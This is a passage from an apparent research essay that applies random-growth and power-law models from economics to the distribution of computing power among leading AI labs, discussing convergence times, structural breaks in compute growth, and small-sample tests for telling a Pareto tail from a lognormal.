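A start-up's founding investment passes this test because the company has no compute when it receives the money. But every developer in a Kesten process receives an addition each year, and founding investment comes only once, so it belongs in the model of entry and exit. Later funding is harder to classify. If investors pay for a larger cluster because the previous one produced a good model, growth depends on size and their money is part of A.

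Cloud credits are closer to Kesten's B if a provider offers similar amounts to companies of different sizes. They matter only for small developers. A credit of $10 million would cover 2.6% of Z.ai's annual compute spending at its early 2025 rate, but only 0.06% of OpenAI's spending that year. Government grants of computing time would work the same way.

A parent company's allocation could be the largest addition. If Google moved another 1% of its 3.4 million running H100e to Google DeepMind, the lab would gain 34,000 H100e, or about 2% of its compute at the end of 2025. That amount depends on Google's size, not DeepMind's. If Google set DeepMind's whole allocation each year without regard to the previous one, A would be zero and B would be the whole allocation. DeepMind's random gains and losses would not compound, and its relative size would follow Google's. A random growth model would then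 have to describe the parent companies instead of their labs.

A minimum viable cluster, the smallest that allows a lab to train competitive models, probably does not act as a reflecting barrier. It would do so only if somebody restored every lab that fell below the minimum to that size. A wealthy parent or a government might do this for one lab, but the others are more likely to close, sell themselves or stop training large models. Malevergne and colleagues call the reflecting version "rather artificial" for firms and assume instead that firms below the minimum exit. The minimum must also rise as the industry grows. A floor at 5% of the five labs' average would have been about 15,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 61,000 a year later.

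A new lab can become large quickly. Within two years of its start in 2023, xAI had about 203,000 H100e, or 14% of the five labs' total. An annual b of several percent is therefore plausible for the leading group, but most of it may come from one or two entrants in a decade. The next such entrant could be one of the newer labs, such as Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab.

When a firm closes in Reed's model, its size disappears, but when one lab buys another, the buyer gets the compute. An acquisition therefore removes a small developer and makes a large one larger. Malevergne and colleagues leave mergers out of their model. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was not the kind of exit these models describe, because the lab kept its compute under a new owner. The exit rate of leading labs is unknown. If it were the 5% a year typical of ordinary firms, all five labs would survive a given year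 77% of the time, so their survival is weak evidence about the rate.

### When the assumptions fail

Additions that grow in proportion to a developer's size raise A instead of contributing to B. An investor who always provides 10% of a lab's existing compute, for example, raises A by 0.1. With no other source of B, the spread of sizes again widens without limit. Additions that rise less than proportionally with size probably leave the exponent unchanged, as Gabaix conjectured in 2009, though he knew of no proof.

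Growth rates that rise with size have a much stronger effect. Forbes and Grosskinsky found that richer British households earn higher returns on their wealth. In their model, wealth eventually grows faster than exponentially, and the richest household's share of total wealth approaches 100%. Additions are too small compared with the wealth of the top households to prevent this. If large AI developers had a similar advantage, early differences between them would matter far more than in a Kesten process, which settles into the same distribution from any starting point.

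The variability of growth may also depend on size. Stanley and co-authors found that it declines with size among American manufacturers, which means that the variance falls roughly as size to the power −0.3. If average growth is the same at all sizes, Gabaix's formula then gives a power-law exponent of 0.7 instead of 1. Steadier growth makes large firms less likely to shrink back into the middle of the distribution, so more of them remain in the tail.

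Luck that persists from year to year usually also makes the tail heavier. *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails* (Beare and Toda, 2017) gives an example in which members switch between 3% and 1% growth and exit at a rate of 4%. The exponent is 2 if they switch every period and approaches 1.33 if they almost never switch. Most of the drop occurs when persistence is very high. But the paper also constructs a case in which members grow only when they change state, so more persistence means less growth and a thinner tail.

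Ignoring persistence in growth rates can lead to a badly wrong exponent. Beare and Toda applied a random growth model to the populations of Japanese towns and cities, using five-yearly census data from 1970 to 2010. With independent growth rates, the model implied an exponent of 8 to 9, but the measured exponent was about 1.3. The model came close to the measured value when places could stay in a fast-growing or slow-growing state for some time.

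Analysts could make the same error with AI developers. Suppose that the correlation between one year's log growth and the next is 0.5, and that it halves with each further year. Over long periods, the variance of total log growth is then three times what it would be if growth were independent from year to year. An analyst who put the one-year s² into the formula for ζ would underestimate how unequal the process makes compute at the top.

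Finally, B may itself be heavy-tailed. *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) gives Grey's result that if the additions have a power-law tail with exponent κ and E[A^κ] is below 1, the sizes also have exponent κ. For example, if growth alone would produce an exponent of 1.4 but the additions have an exponent of 1.1, the sizes have an exponent of 1.1, and the largest developers are mostly those that received an enormous addition rather than those with a long run of lucky growth. Malevergne and colleagues similarly require entrants' starting sizes to have a thinner tail than growth would produce.

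This condition may well fail for AI developers, because a few investors and parent companies can give a new lab more compute than most labs ever accumulate. The histories of individual labs could help show whether growth or very large additions produced the inequality. If growth did, most of today's largest developers would have started at an ordinary size and outgrown their rivals over many years, whereas very large additions would have put many of them near the top almost from the start, as happened with xAI.

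## Whether the distribution has had time to settle

The formulas for the exponent ζ describe the shape of the distribution that a growth process eventually produces, and AI developers may still be far from that distribution. Three claims about them are easy to confuse. The first is that each developer's amount of compute stays roughly constant, which is false, since the five largest American labs together had 4.2 times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. The second is that the distribution of relative sizes stays constant, even if labs swap places within it. The third is that the growth process stays constant, so that the growth factor A and the additions B come from the same distributions every year.

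The formulas for ζ apply only if the growth process has stayed constant long enough for the distribution of developers' relative sizes to lose its initial shape and settle. If the process changes before then, the distribution starts to move towards a different final shape.

The evidence on relative sizes covers only one year and is mixed. The concentration index for the five labs was 0.22 at both the start and the end of 2025. But the log spread rose from 0.34 to 0.42 that year, mainly because SpaceXAI, the smallest lab, fell further behind.

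### How long convergence takes

Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, worked out how quickly a random growth process approaches its stationary distribution. They wanted to explain American incomes, but the mathematics is the same for compute. In the version with a minimum size, the log of relative size, x, drifts down by m a year with variance s² and cannot fall below the floor. The density p of developers at each x then changes according to

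∂p/∂t = m × ∂p/∂x + (s²/2) × ∂²p/∂x².

Any departure from the stationary distribution is a sum of waves of the form e^(−λt) × e^(−mx/s²) × cos(ωx + c), where ω determines how closely spaced the peaks are. Putting this form into the equation gives

λ = m²/(2s²) + s²ω²/2.

Narrow ripples have a large ω and die out quickly. The broadest waves last longest, and they fade at the rate m²/(2s²). Since ζ = 2m/s² in this model, the rate also equals ζ²s²/8. (The result requires that sizes do not start out much more unequal than they will end up. If the starting exponent is less than half the final one, convergence is slower still.)

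The table converts the rate into a half-life. The gap is the total area between the current and final distributions. The four years are roughly the time since the compute build-out began in 2023.

| s | Half-life, ζ = 1 | Gap left after 4 years | Half-life, ζ = 2 | Gap left after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62 years | 96% | 15 years | 84% |
| 0.5 | 22 years | 88% | 5.5 years | 61% |
| 1 | 5.5 years | 61% | 1.4 years | 14% |

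These figures are approximate, because narrower deviations fade first and convergence can be faster in the early years. But the half-life is long in most of the table, and longest where inequality is greatest. This is because a heavy tail includes developers very far above the floor, and the growth process takes a long time to move a developer that far.

The growth rates of the five labs in 2025 had a standard deviation of 0.23. If s is 0.23 and ζ is 1, the half-life is about 105 years. If s is 0.67, the top of the 95% interval, the half-life is still 12 years.

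Convergence can be faster if developers close and new ones replace them. Gabaix and colleagues show that in the version with exit and no floor, the convergence rate equals the exit rate. If 5% of developers close each year, the half-life is 14 years, and if 20% do, it is 3.5 years. With both a floor and exit, the two rates add up. A young industry with 20% exit could settle fairly quickly, but nobody has measured how often leading labs close.

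Growth that depends on size does not necessarily make the distribution settle faster. Gabaix and colleagues prove that the same rate is an upper limit for a wide class of processes in which growth varies with size or over time, as long as growth approaches ordinary random growth among the largest members. The additions in Kesten's process matter less as size increases, so the limit should apply to that process too.

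### Why the tail settles last

The half-lives in the table are averages over the whole distribution, and the top takes longer. To measure this, Gabaix and colleagues weight the gap by size to the power k, so that a higher k puts more emphasis on the largest members. With a floor and no exit, the rate for k between ζ/2 and ζ is

(s²/2) × k × (ζ − k),

which falls to zero as k approaches ζ. With ζ = 1.4 and s = 0.5, the half-life is 11 years for the unweighted gap, 14 years for k = 1 and 43 years for k = 1.3.

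The reason is easy to see in Josef Steindl's 1965 model, the simplest version of exit and replacement. All its members grow at the same steady rate, g. If g suddenly rises, the slope of the distribution at a given multiple of the starting size does not change until the first members to start after the rise reach that size. If relative size grows by 0.2 a year in logs, they take 11.5 years to reach ten times the starting size and 23 years to reach a hundred times. Erzo Luttmer noticed the same problem in data on companies, and Gabaix and colleagues quote his summary: "Gibrat implies 750-year-old firms."

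Compute arrives in large blocks. Such sudden jumps in size do not change the average speed of convergence in the model with exit and no floor, and they slow convergence in the tail.

Gabaix and colleagues tested a random growth model against the share of American income going to the top 1%, which has risen by at least five percentage points since the 1970s. When they raised the variance of income growth in the model from 0.01 in 1973 to 0.025, the simulated share rose far more slowly than the real one. The mismatch is smaller with data on wages alone, but the simulated share still rises too slowly.

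They considered two changes to the model that would fix this. In one, some people, such as founders of successful companies, temporarily belong to a high-growth type and move up the distribution much faster than they would by luck alone. In the other, a change in the economy multiplies everyone's log income by the same number, which helps the rich most. If that number is 1.2, someone with ten times the reference income ends up with about sixteen times, and an exponent of 1.2 drops to 1 immediately. Kasa and Lei's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Dynamics of Inequality* reaches a similar result with a model in which wealthy people put more of their money into uncertain assets with higher average returns, which increases inequality and speeds up convergence.

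Either change could apply to AI developers. A lab with a very successful product may grow unusually fast for several years, and lenders may suddenly become willing to finance much larger expansions at the leading labs than at the others. The distribution of compute could then settle into a new shape within a few years. However, both changes violate Gibrat's law, which the simple formulas for ζ assume, so a distribution that settled this quickly would probably not have the exponent those formulas predict.

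### A test that allows for an unsettled distribution

Instead of assuming that a distribution has settled, an analyst can estimate whether it is on its way to settling at all. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, did this for American wealth. In their model, each household's wealth x grows by a random percentage. Each household also pays a fraction τ of its wealth into a common pool every year and receives an equal share of the pool:

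dx = x(μ dt + σ dW) − τ(x − average x) dt.

Here μ is average growth, σ is its volatility and dW is a random shock. The reallocation rate τ is the net effect of everything that systematically moves wealth between rich and poor, from taxes to rents. If τ is positive, households' wealth drifts towards the average, and relative wealth settles into a stationary distribution with a heavy tail. If τ is zero, the model reduces to Gibrat's, and the spread of relative wealth grows forever. If τ is negative, households' wealth drifts away from the average, the poorest fall into debt, and no stationary distribution exists.

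The fitting method works forward one year at a time:

1. Create a million simulated households in 1917, with a lognormal distribution that matches the real share of wealth held by the richest 10%.
2. Find the τ for which the simulated share after one year equals the real share in the following year.
3. Start from the new simulated distribution and repeat until 2012.

Berman and colleagues took σ from the volatility of the Dow Jones stock index and smoothed the yearly results with a ten-year moving average. The smoothed τ was negative during the stock boom of the 1920s, positive for several decades after the New Deal, and negative again from the mid-1980s. They got the same pattern with other measures of inequality. Even at τ's highest value, 0.02 a year, the distribution would have needed about 50 years to settle.

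They then estimated τ in the conventional way, by finding the value that would eventually produce the observed inequality. This method can only return a positive number, because there is no stationary distribution when τ is negative, so it missed the change in the 1980s. The journal article on the same model, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis*, also finds either no stationary distribution or slow convergence to one.

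The method also has a weakness, because it uses one number, τ, to capture every influence on inequality. A negative τ may mean that the poor are paying the rich or only that the rich earn higher returns, so it is better evidence that the distribution was spreading out than of the cause.

### Running the test on developers

The records for AI developers are much shorter, but they name each developer, so an analyst can follow individual labs. The model predicts that, apart from luck, a lab's relative size moves a fraction τ of the way to the average each year. The table shows the relative sizes implied by Epoch AI's median estimates.

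| Lab | Relative size, end of 2024 | Relative size, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| OpenAI | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Anthropic | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.69 | 0.50 |

DeepMind and Anthropic moved towards the average, and the other three moved away from it. A regression of the change on the initial distance from the average gives τ = 0.08. At that rate the distribution would settle, and a lab's typical distance from the average would halve in about eight years. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so the data are equally compatible with the labs moving further apart. Errors in the 2024 estimates also raise τ, just as they lower the slope in a test of Gibrat's law.

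The answer also depends on which group the labs are compared with. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the five labs' combined compute grew by a factor of 4.2. The labs were already far above the average for all users of AI compute, and they moved about 40% further from it, which corresponds to a τ of around −0.4. Part of this is selection, since Epoch AI chose labs it already knew were large. Still, the leading labs' compute could be settling into stable proportions within the group while growing faster than everyone else's.

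A full version of the test would need annual estimates for perhaps twenty or more developers, including those that later closed. With a million households, Berman and colleagues found that repeated simulations gave almost the same τ, but with twenty developers one lucky lab can change the top share noticeably. An analyst would therefore have to run thousands of simulations for each candidate τ and keep every value that often reproduces the observed shares. Volatility is also hard to estimate, because compute has no equivalent of the Dow Jones index. In the wealth data, any σ between 0.1 and 0.2 gave similar results, but for the labs σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.67.

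The compute build-out is also too recent for a ten-year moving average, and it has lasted only slightly longer than the roughly three years the wealth simulation took to become insensitive to its starting distribution. A negative τ would need a different interpretation too because, unlike household wealth, compute cannot fall below zero. The smallest developers would instead close or stop training large models.

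Blanchet's *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2023) offers an alternative that uses only repeated snapshots of the whole distribution. He uses it to separate the effects of savings, returns, mobility, inheritance and other influences on American wealth since 1962. The method would suit developers whose histories are incomplete, but each snapshot would have to cover far more developers than the five in Epoch AI's data.

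### Processes that never settle

In their study of British households, Forbes and Grosskinsky treat growth without a stationary distribution as the normal case. They argue that average wealth has grown exponentially since at least the industrial revolution, so the relevant version of Kesten's process is the one in which sizes keep growing. If returns do not depend on wealth, wealth follows the same ever-widening lognormal distribution as under Gibrat's law. In a fixed group of independent households, the richest one's share of the total then tends to 100%, even though no household has any advantage.

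Forbes and Grosskinsky modelled returns that rise with wealth by making them proportional to wealth to the power γ − 1, and chose γ = 1.075 to match both survey data and lists of billionaires. The effect is small while annual returns are small. It dominates when a household's annual gain is about as large as the wealth that produced it, and each household's wealth is then roughly proportional to its previous year's wealth to the power γ. A tenfold gap between two households with the same luck then grows to a factor of 12 after one year and about 115 after ten.

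Leading AI labs are already past that point, because they add more compute in a year than they had when the year began. A γ of 1.075 corresponds to a slope of b = 0.075 in the regression of log growth on log size. The five labs' 2025 growth rates are far too few to rule out an advantage of this size.

The British study also shows that a distribution can have a power-law tail without having settled. The model has no stationary distribution, yet its simulations produced realistic power-law tails from several starting points. They also reproduced a bend in the data, where the exponent is about 2 among wealthy households in the survey and about 1 among people on the rich lists. Other researchers have attributed such bends to surveys missing the very rich, but Forbes and Grosskinsky think the British one is too pronounced for that. A similar bend in compute data would be just as hard to interpret,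 because the figures for the top five labs and for smaller developers come from different kinds of sources.

### Breaks in the growth of compute

The growth of compute has changed pace at least twice since 2010. Epoch AI found that training compute for models ranked in the top ten at release grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend with a slowdown fits much better than a constant one. In the preferred version, growth drops to 4.2 times a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9) after about 2018, though the change could have come anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019.

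The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing models that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI left them out. Including them makes growth before the break look faster and lowers growth afterwards to 3.3 times a year. Some slowdown appeared in all 1,000 of Epoch AI's resampled datasets, with or without the two models. But for the wider group of notable models, constant exponential growth described the data about as well as any alternative.

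Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early researchers used only a small part of the compute available to them, so they could expand quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, after which they needed dedicated clusters and better hardware. Large language models show a similar pattern. Their training compute grew very fast until the largest ones caught up with the frontier in about 2020, after which growth slowed to around fivefold a year.

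The second change came in 2023, when chip sales surged after the release of ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 534,000 a year later. The share from Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips rose from 36% to 79%. Growth has since slowed to about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

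Because of these changes, the measured growth rate depends heavily on the period. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, while an estimate for all major chip designers since 2022 was a factor of 3.3 a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by 64 and the second by 390.

A break that affects every developer's growth equally leaves relative sizes unchanged, but the 2023 surge probably affected developers differently. Labs that rent their compute could expand only as fast as cloud companies and investors allowed, whereas DeepMind's parent company already made its own chips. The variability of growth and the size of additions determine ζ, and there are no estimates of either from before 2023 to compare with later ones.

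### The limit on the leading labs' share

Another break is almost certain, because the leading labs cannot grow faster than the world's supply of compute indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, the share of the two leading labs starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, because their compute quadruples while the world's stock triples. After t years it is

20% × (4/3)^t,

which would pass 100% after 5.6 years, or in the middle of 2031 if the starting point is the end of 2025.

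The limit could come sooner. By Epoch AI's November 2026 figure, the world's compute capacity grows 2.6 times in a year. If that rate held and the two labs kept quadrupling their compute each year, they would need the whole supply after 3.7 years. All five labs together had a higher starting share, about 38% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If that share kept growing 1.4 times a year, as it did in 2025, they would need all of the world's compute by late 2028. In practice the limit is below 100%, because recommendation systems, cloud customers and smaller developers will keep some of the chips.

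Faster chip production could postpone the limit, but it would be very expensive. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the supply, spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold annual growth in their compute, even as computing power gets cheaper. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or 7 to 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, growth in the labs' compute must slow to match growth in the world's supply. AI would still progress, because the stock of chips would keep growing and labs could keep training new models with the chips they had.

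The growth process would change as the labs' share of the world's compute neared its limit. While the labs use a minority of that compute, each can expand by taking chips that would otherwise have gone to cloud customers or advertising systems. Once they use nearly all of it, one lab can grow faster than the supply only if another grows more slowly. Their growth factors would become negatively correlated, and a new lab would have to take chips from established ones.

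If the present process began in 2023 and reaches the limit between 2028 and 2031, it will have lasted five to eight years. By then, with ζ = 1, relative sizes would have covered only about a fifth of the distance to their stationary distribution if s = 0.5, and around half even if s = 1. The growth process is therefore likely to change before its stationary distribution describes the developers well.

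### Forecasting with a fixed shape

A forecaster can still assume that the distribution will keep its current shape over a short horizon, because a distribution that takes decades to settle changes little in a year, whether or not it is stationary. If the five labs' growth is proportional, with σ = 0.23, their log spread would rise from 0.42 to 0.48 after one year and 0.66 after five. The typical ratio between the largest and smallest of five such labs would rise from 2.7 to 3.0 and then 4.7. The change in the first year is smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates, but the change over five years is not.

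The assumption works better for ranks than for named labs. With the same σ, a given lab's size relative to the typical lab would ordinarily change by a factor of about 1.5 over three years, even if the largest, second-largest and third-largest labs kept the same relative sizes. Anthropic may have caught up with OpenAI by the end of 2026. A forecast of Anthropic's compute based on its 2025 share would then be badly wrong, but a forecast of the second-largest lab's compute could still be about right.

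It is riskier to assume that a lab's share of the world's compute stays fixed. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading lab's share by a factor of 1.5, so that the leader's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year and fortyfold by the end of 2027. With a constant share, it would have grown only about tenfold. In 2025 the world's stock tripled, which was faster than Dean expected, and OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 4.5, so its share rose by a factor of 1.5, as he had forecast.

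Using today's distribution to infer the process behind it is harder to justify, even over short horizons. An analyst who measures ζ, assumes it has stopped changing and solves for the share of compute that comes from additions will always get a positive answer if ζ is above 1. This can mislead. In Berman and colleagues' comparison, the same reasoning gave positive reallocation in decades when the year-by-year method gave negative reallocation.

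## Telling a power law from a lognormal in small samples

Proportional growth alone produces a lognormal, but combined with additions, a floor or the replacement of failed developers, it produces a power-law tail. The shape of the tail could therefore help show which process made developers so unequal, if there were enough developers to measure it. Researchers have tried the available statistical tools mostly on cities, where the data are far better, and still disagreed for years about a single American census.

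### Why a straight line proves little

If sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a plot of the logarithm of the chance of exceeding x against the logarithm of x is a straight line with slope −ζ. Researchers have often taken a straight line on such a plot as evidence of a power law, but a lognormal can look almost as straight. Its density is

p(x) = 1/(xσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ is the average of log size. Taking logarithms gives

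ln p(x) = −ln x − (ln x − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant.

Differentiating with respect to ln x shows how steeply the density falls on a log–log plot:

local slope = 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ².

On log-log axes, a Pareto density falls with a constant slope of ζ + 1, while a lognormal density falls with a slope of 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ². The lognormal's apparent ζ is therefore (ln x − μ)/σ², which is zero at the median and rises by ln 10/σ², or about 2.30/σ², each time x grows tenfold.

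| σ | Change in slope over a factor of ten |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.17 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

With σ = 3, a lognormal's apparent exponent might rise from 1.00 to 1.26 over a factor of ten, which is hard to see among scattered points. Dodds plots a lognormal with σ = 10 next to a power law, and the two nearly coincide over four factors of ten. He warns that a density slope close to 1 may indicate a wide lognormal. Kumar and Manning's training runs have a slope close to 1 near the frontier, so a very wide lognormal could describe them.

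Small samples make it harder to tell a power law from a lognormal. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal with σ = 2 and an exponential distribution, keeping only values above a common minimum. All three samples looked roughly straight on a log–log plot.

### Two ways to estimate the exponent

If sizes above a cutoff u follow a Pareto distribution, the log excesses ln(x/u) follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/ζ. The Hill estimator, which dates from 1975, is therefore one divided by the average log excess. For k members above the cutoff,

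ζ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)],

with a standard error of about ζ/√k. A hundred observations give an error of 10%. When Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a power law with ζ = 1.5, this method returned 1.50, with an error of 0.02. A straight line fitted to the log–log histogram of the same values put ζ at 0.39 and reported an error of only 0.05.

Economists often regress log rank on log size instead, which works better than a histogram but is biased in small samples. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, show that subtracting one half from each rank removes most of the bias:

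ln(rank − ½) = a − ζ × ln(size).

The correction works because the average log size of the member with rank t depends on the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 1), which ln(t − ½) tracks more closely than ln t does. The standard error is ζ√(2/n), where n is the number of members in the regression. This is much larger than the error regression software reports, because the software treats the ranked sizes as independent. In simulations with a true exponent of 1 and 50 observations, the ordinary regression gave an average of 0.92 and a reported error of 0.024, although its estimates varied by 0.185. The corrected regression gave 1.01 with an error of 0.20. For the 135 largest American metropolitan areas in 1991, it gave 1.05 with an error of 0.13, which is consistent with Zipf's law.

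Both methods depend on the cutoff. Gabaix and Ibragimov also simulated 2,000 values from a distribution that becomes a power law with exponent 4 only far into its tail. The estimated exponent averaged 3.4 when they used the top 50 values and 2.1 when they used the top 500, because a lower cutoff includes values from outside the power-law range.

### Testing the power law itself

Either method returns an exponent for any set of unequal numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend a longer procedure:

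1. Try every possible cutoff and keep the one at which the fitted power law is closest to the data, as measured by the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
2. Estimate the exponent above that cutoff by maximum likelihood, which for continuous data is the Hill estimator.
3. Generate about 2,500 artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fit each one in the same way, and count how often the gap is larger than in the real data. Reject the power law if this happens 10% of the time or less.
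4. Compare the likelihood of the data under the power law with their likelihood under alternatives such as the lognormal, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

The third step can reject a power law but can't confirm one. In their simulations, samples of up to about 100 values from a lognormal or an exponential distribution typically passed it.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed the third step, including the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans. Only one dataset, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, fitted a power law and had no plausible alternative. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of files downloaded from the web.

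American cities were among the undecided cases. The procedure set a cutoff of about 52,000 inhabitants, which left 580 cities and gave ζ = 1.37, with an error of 0.08. The power law passed the third step easily, but it and the lognormal fit the data almost equally well.

### The dispute over American cities

In *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, Eeckhout (2004) used the 2000 census to study all 25,359 American cities, towns and villages, whereas earlier work had covered only the largest. He found that their sizes were close to a lognormal with μ = 7.28 and σ = 1.75, as Gibrat's law predicts. He also argued that the apparent Pareto exponent rises with the size cutoff, as expected if the tail is lognormal.

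Levy (2009), in a comment also titled *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, objected that the largest 0.6% of cities, which hold more than 23% of the population, follow a power law instead. Eeckhout (2009) replied, under the same title, that these cities are within the 95% confidence band of the fitted lognormal, and that Levy's log–log plot exaggerates small deviations among the top ranks. He also objected to choosing a cutoff after looking at the data, since a researcher could pick the one that makes the lognormal look worst.

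Eeckhout was right about the band, but it is too wide to test the tail. It allows an error of 142 ranks anywhere in the distribution, so it would allow more than a hundred cities the size of New York. His lognormal implies about 90 cities with a log size above 12 (roughly 163,000 people), but there are about 150. The band allows that excess, though it is far larger than chance would normally produce.

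*Gibrat's law for cities* (Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, 2009) uses a test designed for this comparison. It takes the sizes above a cutoff and computes their log excesses, the log of each size divided by the cutoff. If sizes are Pareto, the log excesses are exponential, so their standard deviation equals their mean. If sizes are lognormal, the log excesses follow the upper part of a bell curve, and their standard deviation is smaller than their mean. The test divides the standard deviation by the mean and rejects the Pareto if the ratio is too far below 1. It is "uniformly most powerful unbiased", meaning that no other unbiased test with the same false alarm rate is more likely to detect a lognormal, whatever the lognormal's parameters.

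The test did not reject the Pareto for the roughly 1,000 largest cities, but it did once the sample included many smaller ones. The exponent for the top 1,000 was 1.4, with an error of 0.1. Only the twenty largest cities were compatible with Zipf's law. Malevergne and colleagues concluded that both sides had been partly right, because the large cities follow a power law and the rest follow a lognormal.

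The test can't rule out every lognormal, because a Pareto tail is the limit of a lognormal tail as σ grows. But its result is good evidence against the lognormal that Eeckhout fitted. With 1,000 cities from that distribution, the test would have rejected the Pareto well over 90% of the time, compared with about one time in eight with only the largest 100.

Their graphical comparison is less convincing. It uses simulated lognormals with σ = 1.25, although Eeckhout had reported 1.75. With the correct value, a lognormal gives a Hill estimate of 1.42 for the top 1,000 cities, almost exactly what they measured. For the top 100, however, the lognormal's estimate rises to 1.85, while the estimate from the real data stays near 1.4.

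The exponent also depends on what counts as a city. It was 1.05 for metropolitan areas and about 1.4 for legally defined cities, partly because New York has 21 million people by the first definition and 8 million by the second. Anyone measuring AI developers has to make a similar choice, such as whether to count Google or Google DeepMind as the developer.

### What five labs can show

Using SpaceXAI as the cutoff in Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 leaves four labs for the Hill estimator. Their log excesses are 1.04 for OpenAI, 0.95 for Google DeepMind, 0.66 for Anthropic and 0.48 for Meta Superintelligence Labs, totaling 3.13. The estimated exponent is therefore 4/3.13, or about 1.3, with a standard error of 0.64. The corrected rank regression gives 1.8, with a standard error of 1.1.

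The usual standard error is unreliable with so few labs. An exact calculation, assuming a Pareto distribution, gives a 95% interval for ζ from 0.35 to 2.8. A developer at least as large as SpaceXAI would have a 45% chance of being more than ten times SpaceXAI's size at the lower end of this interval, and a 1 in 630 chance at the upper end. Zipf's law (ζ = 1) is well within the interval, but so are tails thin enough to make a runaway leader very unlikely. With four log excesses, the Hill estimator is also a third too high on average, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.96. The corrected estimate's closeness to 1 is not evidence for Zipf's law, because the correction does not narrow the interval.

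The result depends largely on the gap between Meta's lab and SpaceXAI. The sum of 3.13 is the total of the gaps between neighbouring labs, each multiplied by the number of labs above it, and this gap contributes 62% of that total.

The Hill estimate can't show whether the labs' compute is lognormal, because it assumes a Pareto distribution. The test that Malevergne and colleagues used does address the question, and on these figures it rejects the Pareto with a p-value of about 0.04. This result is fragile, because the p-value would be 0.24 if Anthropic had 730,000 H100e, as its cloud spending suggests. Even a firm rejection would not establish a lognormal, since the test would also reject the Pareto for any other distribution in which the largest labs are bunched together.

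The leading lab stands out less than leading cities do. *Universal power law and condensation of wealth or population* (2026) fitted a Pareto distribution to the cities ranked 2nd to 40th in each of 53 countries. The pooled exponent was about 1.1, and the largest cities tended to be bigger than the fit predicts. OpenAI, by contrast, had only 10% more compute than DeepMind on the median estimates. In random samples that follow Zipf's law, a lead of 10% or less occurs about 9% of the time.

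### How many developers would be enough

Distinguishing ζ = 1 from ζ = 1.5 would take about 50 developers above the cutoff. The error in the logarithm of the Hill estimate is about 1/√k, and the two exponents differ by ln 1.5, or 0.41. To detect this difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, it must be 2.8 standard errors, so

k = (2.8 / 0.41)² ≈ 48.

An exact calculation gives 51 observations. The rank regression needs about twice as many, because its variance is twice as large. Distinguishing a tail exponent of 1 from one of 1.1 would take nearly 900.

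If Zipf's law held from OpenAI down, the 50th-largest developer would have about 35,000 H100e, slightly more than Z.ai has. An analyst would therefore need reliable figures for every developer down to that size.

Distinguishing a Pareto from a lognormal takes even more data, and the amount depends on how far up the distribution the cutoff is. If the developers above the cutoff are the upper half of a lognormal, the most powerful test needs about 75 of them to reject the Pareto 80% of the time. If they are the top fifth, it needs about 180, out of 900 developers in total. A lognormal looks more like a Pareto the higher the cutoff, so a list of only the largest developers is the worst kind of sample for telling the two apart.

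Adding more years for the same labs helps much less than adding labs. A lab that is large one year is usually large the next, so its yearly figures are not independent observations. In one of Gabaix and Ibragimov's simulations, each value depended strongly on the one before. With 50 observations, the corrected formula gave an average standard error of 0.30, but the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.56.

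### What distorts the tail

Estimation error matters less than the small number of labs. If Epoch AI's errors are independent, they add about 0.24 of uncertainty to the Hill estimate, compared with 0.64 from having only four log excesses. But errors can also create the appearance of a tail. If all five labs had the same compute, errors of the size Epoch AI reports would still produce an exponent of around 3.

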